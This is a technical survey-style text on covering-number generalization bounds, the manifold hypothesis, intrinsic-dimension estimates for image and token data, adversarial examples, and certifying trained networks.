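Counting parameters gives no useful bound when a network has more parameters than samples. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, avoid counting networks altogether. They divide the space of labelled inputs into $K$ cells, fixed in advance, and assume that the trained network's loss at a training sample differs by at most $\varepsilon$ from its loss anywhere else in the same cell. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

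$$|\text{expected loss} - \text{training loss}| \le \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2K\log 2 + 2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The number of cells comes from the covering number of the input space. For data on a $d$-dimensional manifold, *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (2020) uses $(C/r)^d$ as the covering number.

The term $\varepsilon$ accounts for variation within cells. The remaining error comes from the difference between each cell's probability and its share of the samples. The absolute values of these differences sum to twice the largest deviation for any union of cells. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the deviation for one union, and a union bound extends this to all $2^K$ of them. Since $\log 2^K = K \log 2$, the resulting bound contains the covering number $K$ rather than $\log K$.

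With $K = 10^{10}$, reducing the square root to 0.1 requires 1.4 trillion samples. With 1.2 million samples, the bound is vacuous once $K$ exceeds about 870,000.

The bound depends on the weights but not on the number of hidden units. Suppose the activation function has slope at most 1 and the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most 2. In a network with ten layers, the loss can then change up to 1,024 times as fast as the input. Keeping $\varepsilon$ fixed requires cells 1,024 times smaller in diameter, which multiplies $K$ by about $10^{30}$ for $d = 10$.

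Xu and Mannor asked whether the dependence on $K$ could be reduced. In *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022) replace $K$ with the number of cells that contain training samples, leaving $K$ only in a logarithm. For 1.2 million samples, $K = 10^{10}$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the new term is about 0.12 if the samples occupy 100 cells, but above 1 if they occupy 10,000. The gain is large only when many samples share each cell. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that if the cell probabilities, sorted by size, decay exponentially, the number of occupied cells grows only like a power of $\log n$.

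### Smooth manifolds that are hard to learn on

Learning can be hard even when the data manifold has low dimension and bounded curvature and the target is a small network. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) proves this with a curve like the Gray-code path from the section on covering numbers. Each coordinate there lies between 0 and 1, so the data lie in a cube of diameter $\sqrt D$.

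To give the curve reach $R$, Kiani and colleagues repeat each bit of the Gray code about $4R^2$ times, so that flipping one bit moves the curve a distance of about $2R$. This leaves $D/(4R^2)$ free bits, and the curve passes near $2^{D/(4R^2)}$ corners. If $R$ grows more slowly than $D^{\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha < 1/2$, the number of corners is exponential in a power of $D$.

The target is a *parity function*, which indicates whether the sum of an unknown subset of the bits is even or odd. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute it on bit strings by adding up the chosen bits and applying a zigzag function to the sum. Consecutive strings in a Gray code mostly differ in the last bits, so the first half of the bits are exactly 0 or 1 on almost all of the curve. A random point on the curve therefore gives the learner an almost uniformly random bit string.

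The theorem applies to learners that use *statistical queries*. Such a learner can query the average of any bounded function of the input and label, and receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance $t$. Gradient descent is a learner of this kind when its gradients are estimates of averages.

For any fixed query, the correct answer is nearly the same for almost all parity functions, because two different random bit strings have independent labels when the subset is random. The average answer over all parity functions is therefore within the tolerance for nearly every target, so each query rules out only an exponentially small share of the targets. For $D = 1000$, $R = 0.5$ and $t = 0.001$, the learner needs more than $10^{140}$ queries.

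The obstacle is computation rather than a lack of data. This example has at most $2^{500}$ targets, so their metric entropy is below 350, and on the order of a thousand exact samples identify the right one. For parity functions, a learner that sees individual samples can find the target quickly by solving linear equations modulo 2. Kiani and colleagues therefore add a second theorem, which shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a different set of target networks on the curve if a certain kind of pseudorandom generator exists.

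Kiani and colleagues call a sequence of manifolds with fixed $d$ efficiently sampleable if a number of samples polynomial in $D$ and $1/r$ forms a net of radius $r$ that covers all but a small share of the probability. By the coupon-collector argument, this holds when the volume is polynomial in $D$ and the density is not too uneven. It also holds for complete manifolds whose Ricci curvature, which governs how fast volume grows with distance, is above a fixed positive constant. Spheres of fixed radius are an example.

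The proof then uses a predictor that gives each point the label of its nearest training sample. A network of constant depth, whose width and weights are polynomial in $D$, has a Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ polynomial in $D$. A net of radius $\varepsilon/\Lambda$ keeps the error below $\varepsilon$, and for fixed $d$ it has polynomially many points. But the degree of the polynomial grows with $d$. Even with $\Lambda = D$, the image example with $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would need on the order of $10^{61}$ samples.

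In experiments by Kiani and colleagues, networks trained on 1,000 samples from a 10-dimensional sphere reached low test error in every ambient dimension tested. On the Gray-code curve with reach 0.5, training succeeded only when the ambient dimension was small, even though the network received fresh samples at every step.

Kiani and colleagues show that the volume is polynomial if the reach grows faster than $\sqrt D$. A closed manifold inside the cube cannot have a reach above $\sqrt D/2$, so this result applies only to pieces with a boundary. Kiani and colleagues leave open the case in between, where the reach is proportional to $\sqrt D$. If images are rescaled to length about 1, this corresponds to a reach that stays fixed as the number of pixels grows.

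## When the network is trained and the data are real

Most theorems so far assume random weights and inputs that lie exactly on a low-dimensional set. Engineers train their networks on data such as photographs and text, so each condition of the covering argument needs to be checked separately.

### Weights that depend on the data

Gradient descent computes the weights from the training data, so they no longer meet the independence condition of the five steps. The union bound still holds, but there is no longer a small failure probability at each net point to sum. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, caution that properties of random networks may not hold in trained ones.

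Some guarantees avoid the problem because they rely on randomness drawn after training. In compressed sensing, the measurement matrix can be drawn when the generator is already fixed, and a diffusion sampler draws fresh noise for every image. When the guarantee concerns the trained weights, theorists have three main ways to handle the problem.

One approach is to make the network so wide that training hardly moves each unit's weights. Take the single-layer network with 53,300 units from the section on ReLU networks, and suppose training changes its weights by a total of 1, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. At an input of length 1, the output can change by as much as 1, which is enough to fit a label. But if the change is spread evenly, each weight vector moves by only 0.004, compared with its length of about 388, and at most about 0.35 per cent of the units can switch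 on or off at a typical input. A uniform guarantee for the initial weights therefore still holds after training, with a small correction.

Keeping each unit's movement small requires a wide network. If the total movement doubles, the network needs four times as many units to keep the movement per unit the same, and the theorem for two curves needed a width of order $L^{99}$ to control the changes during training. Such a network also keeps nearly the same features it had at the start, so the theory describes a kernel method. In 2019, Sanjeev Arora and co-authors computed the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. It classified about 77 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, roughly 6 points fewer than a trained network of the same architecture. The best trained networks had passed 99 per cent by 2021. The kernel regime therefore accounts for much, but not all, of what networks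 can do on this task.

Another repair extends the union bound to every weight setting that training could return, so that it holds however the weights depend on the data. The randomness of the initial weights is too weak to support this larger union bound. A single-layer network has $mD$ weights, so the metric entropy of a ball of weight settings is proportional to $mD$, while the exponent in the concentration inequality is about $m\varepsilon^2/8$. Both grow linearly in $m$, so extra width does not help.

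Proofs of this kind use the randomness of the training samples instead. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues, for example, applies to whichever network in a class fits the samples best. Its error term is the number of weights divided by the number of samples. For images with 150,528 values, the network with 53,300 units has 8 billion weights. ImageNet has only 1.2 million images, so the bound gives no information.

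The easiest fix is to test the trained network on fresh data, which are independent of its weights. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 test images are enough to estimate the error rate to within 1.6 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence. If the network makes no mistakes on them, its error rate is below 0.05 per cent with the same confidence.

This guarantee is an average over the distribution of the test images. A guarantee for every input would need a test image in every cell of $M$, which for the 10-dimensional sphere at radius 0.1 takes about 2.3 trillion random images. If engineers use the test results to choose among networks, the chosen network is also no longer independent of the test images, and the bound must cover all the candidates. For 100 candidates fixed in advance, the margin rises from 1.6 to 2.2 points.

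### Steeper networks

Training can also raise the Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$. If two images at distance $g$ have the labels $+1$ and $-1$, any network that fits both has $\Lambda \ge 2/g$, which is 200 for images 0.01 apart. Little theory describes how $\Lambda$ grows during training. Dirksen and colleagues mention an extension from random to trained networks for smooth activation functions and weights that stay near their initial values. They leave the ReLU case to future work.

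The effect of increasing $\Lambda$ depends on where $\Lambda$ enters the bound. The table shows the effect of a tenfold increase.

| Guarantee | Dependence on $\Lambda$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with a generator, $k = 20$ | logarithm | 740 more measurements |
| Random network, $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | logarithm | 18,400 more units |
| Copying the nearest label, $d = 10$ | power $d$ | $10^{10}$ times as many samples |

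The generator in the first row may be a trained network, since the matrix is random and independent of it. Training can make the generator much steeper with little effect on the bound. The last row describes the usual situation for a trained classifier, whose labels come only from samples.

The effect of overestimating $\Lambda$ depends on the same difference. Computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard, as Dirksen and colleagues note, so engineers rely on upper bounds. If each of ten layers stretches distances by at most a factor of 2, multiplying these factors gives an upper bound of 1,024. If the true constant is 10, using this bound adds about 37,000 units in the second row and multiplies the number of samples in the last row by $10^{20}$.

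A proof can sometimes use only the network's slope along $M$. If $M$ has reach $\tau$, a path inside $M$ of length at most $2\tau\arcsin(r/2\tau)$ joins any two of its points at distance $r < 2\tau$. For $r \le \tau$, this is less than 5 per cent longer than the straight line. If the proof moves from a net point to its neighbour along such a path, the bound doesn't depend on the slope in other directions. A network can therefore satisfy a good guarantee on $M$ and still be very steep in the directions that leave it.

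### The measured dimension of images

Most estimates of intrinsic dimension use distances between neighbouring data points. In $d$ dimensions, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies the number of samples in it by about $2^d$. The tenth-nearest neighbour of a point is therefore about 7 per cent farther away than the fifth-nearest if $d = 10$, and less than 2 per cent farther if $d = 40$. The maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat d$ at a point averages the logarithms of such ratios and inverts the result:

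$$\frac{1}{\hat d} = \frac{\log(\rho_k/\rho_1) + \log(\rho_k/\rho_2) + \dots + \log(\rho_k/\rho_{k-1})}{k-1},$$

where $\rho_j$ is the distance from the point to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. Averaging $1/\hat d$ over the data and inverting again gives one number for the whole set.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this method to common image collections with $k$ between 3 and 20. They estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST's handwritten digits, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images each have 150,528 values. To check the method, they generated pictures of dogs with a network, varying only ten of its latent inputs, and the estimates settled near 10.

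The check covers only low dimensions, and the method is biased in high dimensions. Its formula assumes that the nearest neighbours are close enough for $M$ to look flat and evenly sampled, which requires a number of samples exponential in $d$. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show on simulated manifolds that neighbour-distance estimates are too low and the shortfall grows quickly with the true dimension.

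Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, correct for this by comparing the neighbour distances in a data set, and the angles between neighbours, with those in simulated samples of the same size from balls of known dimension. For ImageNet pictures of butterflies, the estimated dimension is 22 to 28 if both the average and the spread of the angles must match, and 55 to 59 if only the spread must match.

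A controlled test supports the higher figures. Huang, Chen and Chung generated data of dimension 70 whose points varied in overall size, as images vary in contrast. Matching both angular quantities gave an estimate of about 23, while matching only the spread gave about 67.

Diffusion models give another way to estimate the dimension of $M$. When the noise is weak, the score at a noisy point points back towards $M$. The scores around one image therefore span the directions perpendicular to $M$, and the number of remaining directions is the dimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and describes the much lower earlier figures as severe underestimates.

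| Data | Method | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all digits | neighbour distances | 7–13 |
| CIFAR-10 | neighbour distances | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | neighbour distances | 26–43 |
| ImageNet, butterflies | calibrated distances and angles | 22–59 |
| MNIST, single digits | diffusion model | 66–152 |

Estimates of intrinsic dimension differ even for the simplest digit. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight methods on about 6,700 images of the digit 1 and obtained values from 8 to 85, although seven of the eight were below 16. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), the estimate for the same digit also depends on scale, rising from 8 to 13 as the neighbourhoods shrink. At small scales, scanner noise and other fine variation count as extra dimensions.

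This uncertainty is tolerable for bounds that are linear in $d$, since replacing 43 with 152 makes a network or a sampling run about 3.5 times as large. It is not tolerable for sample counts, because covering the unit ball with balls of radius 0.1 takes at least $10^{43}$ of them in 43 dimensions and $10^{152}$ in 152. All these estimates are also made at scales set by the distances between neighbouring images or by the lowest noise level a model has learned, and none of these scales is as small as the net radii of $10^{-5}$ and below that appear in the proofs.

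### Data that are not one smooth manifold

Assigning a single dimension to a whole data set assumes that the data lie on a single manifold. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that each class of images lies on its own manifold, disconnected from the others. Their evidence uses generators that map latent noise continuously to images. Such a generator has a connected range, so it cannot match disconnected data.

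Brown and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class, with the same architecture as a single generator for all classes and the same total computation. This improved a standard image-quality score on MNIST, where lower is better, from 19.1 to 13.5. The separate generators have more parameters in total, but these did not cause the gain, since splitting the images at random instead of by class worsened the score to 23.7. CIFAR-100 was an exception, perhaps because it has few images per class. The estimated dimension varied between classes in most of the data sets.

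As an earlier section showed, covering arguments easily handle unions of manifolds with different dimensions, but the largest dimension determines the covering number at small radii. A bound should therefore use the dimension of the highest-dimensional class, because an average over the whole data set can understate it. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) separates pieces of different dimension by using a diffusion model to estimate the dimension around each point.

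Even the images in a single class can fail to form a smooth manifold. In *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005) study images of an object that moves or turns. If the object has sharp edges, the family of images has no tangent plane anywhere, because the distance between images grows like the square root of the shift, as described in the earlier sections. They fitted planes to images of a disk shifted by small amounts. The best planes for shifts up to 1/4 and up to 1/8 differed by about 30 degrees, and the planes keep turning as the shifts get smaller. When a face of a rotating cube comes into view, the family also has a cusp, where the planes on the two sides differ.

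The covering number of such a family is still a power of $1/r$, so the five steps still work. Proofs that treat short chords as nearly tangent, such as those for random projections, fail for such a family. Blurring the images by any fixed amount makes the family differentiable. A blur of width $h$ moves an image by about $\sqrt h$, so a proof that allows an error of 0.1 could work with images blurred by about 0.01 of their width.

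For text, the evidence against a manifold is stronger. A language model first turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) counts how many tokens lie within distance $t$ of a given token. On a $d$-dimensional manifold the count grows like $t^d$ for small $t$, so its logarithm plotted against $\log t$ is a straight line of slope $d$. The paper rejects the hypothesis for that token if the slope changes by a statistically significant amount.

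| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a manifold | Median slope at small distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test, but passing it is not evidence for a manifold. Robinson and colleagues also point to the slopes, which vary widely within each model. Half of Mistral7B's tokens have slopes below 9 or above 220. But some slopes are poor measures of dimension. At a slope of 4,096, the count would rise from one token to the whole vocabulary while the distance grew by 0.25 per cent, which means only that the distances are almost equal. A rejection can also mean that the tokens lie on a manifold with very small reach, in which case the covering lemma would need a very fine net.

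Schulte and Rügamer point out that a vocabulary is finite, and a finite set has dimension zero. The covering argument does not need a manifold here, because the set is its own net. For prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, the metric entropy is at most $1000 \log 50{,}257$, or about 10,800, however the embeddings are arranged. At 800 random units per unit of entropy, a uniform guarantee over all such prompts would take about 8.7 million units.

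Estimates of the dimension of the signals inside a network usually rise over the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer prove that a Lipschitz map cannot raise the dimension of its inputs, so a rising estimate must reflect something other than a rise in dimension. In language models they trace it to growing distances between signals, which make all neighbours almost equally far away. The covering number at a fixed radius can still rise, because a layer that doubles distances makes the set larger relative to the balls.

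### Inputs just off the manifold

Real images lie near any manifold $M$ that approximates them, but not exactly on it. Suppose the data fill a tube of radius $s$ around $M$. The tube contains a $D$-dimensional ball of radius $s$, and covering this ball takes at least $(s/r)^D$ balls of radius $r < s$.

In the image example for random features, $D = 150{,}528$ and $r = 6.4 \times 10^{-5}$, in units where distances between images are of order 1. For $s = 0.01$, the metric entropy of the tube is at least

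$$150{,}528 \times \log\frac{0.01}{6.4\times10^{-5}} \approx 760{,}000,$$

compared with about 108 for the 10-dimensional manifold. The required number of features rises from 176,000 to 1.2 billion. A tube of this radius is thin. If the brightness values of two typical images differ by 0.3 of the full range, independent noise of less than one level in 256 moves an image that far.

Theorems about average error can handle thickness more easily. Zhang and colleagues leave out a region of low probability, and they cite an earlier regression result for data in a tube whose radius is limited by the reach. Neither approach gives a guarantee for every input in the tube.

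A uniform guarantee on $M$ extends to nearby points if the error is Lipschitz in the whole space. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ on $M$ and has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, it is at most $\varepsilon + \Lambda s$ at distance $s$ from $M$. For random features, $\Lambda \approx 2.8$, so moving both images of a pair by 0.01 adds at most 0.056 to the kernel error, and no net is necessary for the tube around $M$. A trained network may have no useful bound of this kind.

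*Adversarial examples* are small changes to an input, usually invisible to people, that make a network give a wrong answer. Melamed and colleagues prove that they exist for two-layer ReLU networks whose training data lie in a linear subspace. Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight vector by a combination of training inputs, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value however long training lasts.

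As a result, the output has a large slope in directions that contain no data. With initial weights of variance $1/D$, a 10-dimensional subspace and half the units active, the gradient perpendicular to the subspace has length at least about 0.5. The proof also constructs a perturbation that flips the label. If the output is 1 and a quarter of the units are active with output weights of the opposite sign, the perturbation has length at most 45, compared with 388 for a typical input. The same perturbation direction works for all inputs with the same predicted label. The network may therefore classify every point of the subspace correctly and still misclassify some point within this distance of each one.

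This second theorem requires many more empty directions than hidden units, which limits it to about 200 units for images of this size. Both theorems require the data to lie in a linear subspace. A curved low-dimensional manifold, such as the slow helix, can span all $D$ coordinates, and training can then change the weights in every direction. Melamed and colleagues also show that smaller initial weights, or a penalty on large weights, make the network more robust, because both shrink the random part of the weights that the data do not affect.

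Random noise rarely causes these failures. A random perturbation of length $s$ changes the output by about $s$ times the gradient's length divided by $\sqrt D$, which is 1/388 of the change from the worst perturbation of the same length. Good performance on noisy images is therefore weak evidence of good performance on adversarial ones.

Experiments on larger networks fit this account. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of inputs that a classifier assigns to one class with more than 90 per cent confidence. They sampled this set by repeatedly starting from random noise and changing the pixels until the classifier was confident. For a standard ImageNet network, the samples varied substantially in more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images of a class.

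Their measure counts the linear directions in which the samples vary, so a curve through all the corners of a cube would also score high. A neighbour-distance estimate, which is a lower bound here, still gave at least 3,450 for the image classifier CLIP, against about 45 for natural images. Strictly, the set of inputs classified with more than 90 per cent confidence always has the full dimension $D$, because confidence varies continuously and stays above 90 per cent in a small ball around each point, so the measurements describe how far the set extends.

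Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set that extends in almost every direction passes close to every image, so a small change to an image can reach it. Across 18 networks, those whose sets had lower dimension were harder to fool. This is a correlation, and their mathematical argument covers only random ellipsoids. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the input dimension grows. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

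### Certifying a particular model

Applying a covering theorem to a particular classifier of photographs requires specifying $M$, and nobody can list a net of all natural images. At $d = 43$ the list would be too long in any case. The other inputs are also hard to obtain. Robinson and colleagues note that the reach is difficult to estimate from samples, and that an earlier test for whether data lie on a manifold of given reach is unusable because its key constants were not published. The Lipschitz constant is hard to compute, and most of the theorems in earlier sections contain constants that nobody has worked out.

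Roy and colleagues support the covering-number assumption in their theorems about diffusion models by citing measured dimensions of images, including those of Pope and colleagues. These dimensions were measured at much larger distances than the radius in the proof.

Defenders can reply that such theorems are meant to explain scaling, so they do not have to certify any model. Roy and colleagues present theirs as a reason why rectified flow works well on images despite their many pixels. Such an explanation must still make correct predictions, some of which can be tested. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish two dog breeds in generated images. When the number of free latent variables rose from 16 to 128, the classifiers needed more training images to reach the same error. Enlarging the images from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels, with the number of free latent variables fixed,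 made almost no difference.

That experiment supports the claim that average error depends on intrinsic dimension, at least for generated images whose dimension has a known upper limit. It does not test a uniform guarantee. The enlarged pictures also contained no new detail, whereas a higher resolution can add fine texture and noise to real photographs, and their intrinsic dimension may then grow with the number of pixels.

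For explicit families of inputs, a net can be used to certify a trained network directly. For example, a net of 360 angles can cover all rotations of one image. If the score of the correct class exceeds every other score by more than $2\Lambda r$ at each of these angles, where $\Lambda$ bounds the slope of each score and $r$ is the radius of the net, then the network classifies every rotation correctly. This argument doesn't require random weights or independence, and it applies after any kind of training. It takes one evaluation per net point, so the computation grows with the covering number. Adding 100 shifts in each of two directions raises the count from 360 to 3.6 million, which is still feasible, but each further transformation multiplies it again.
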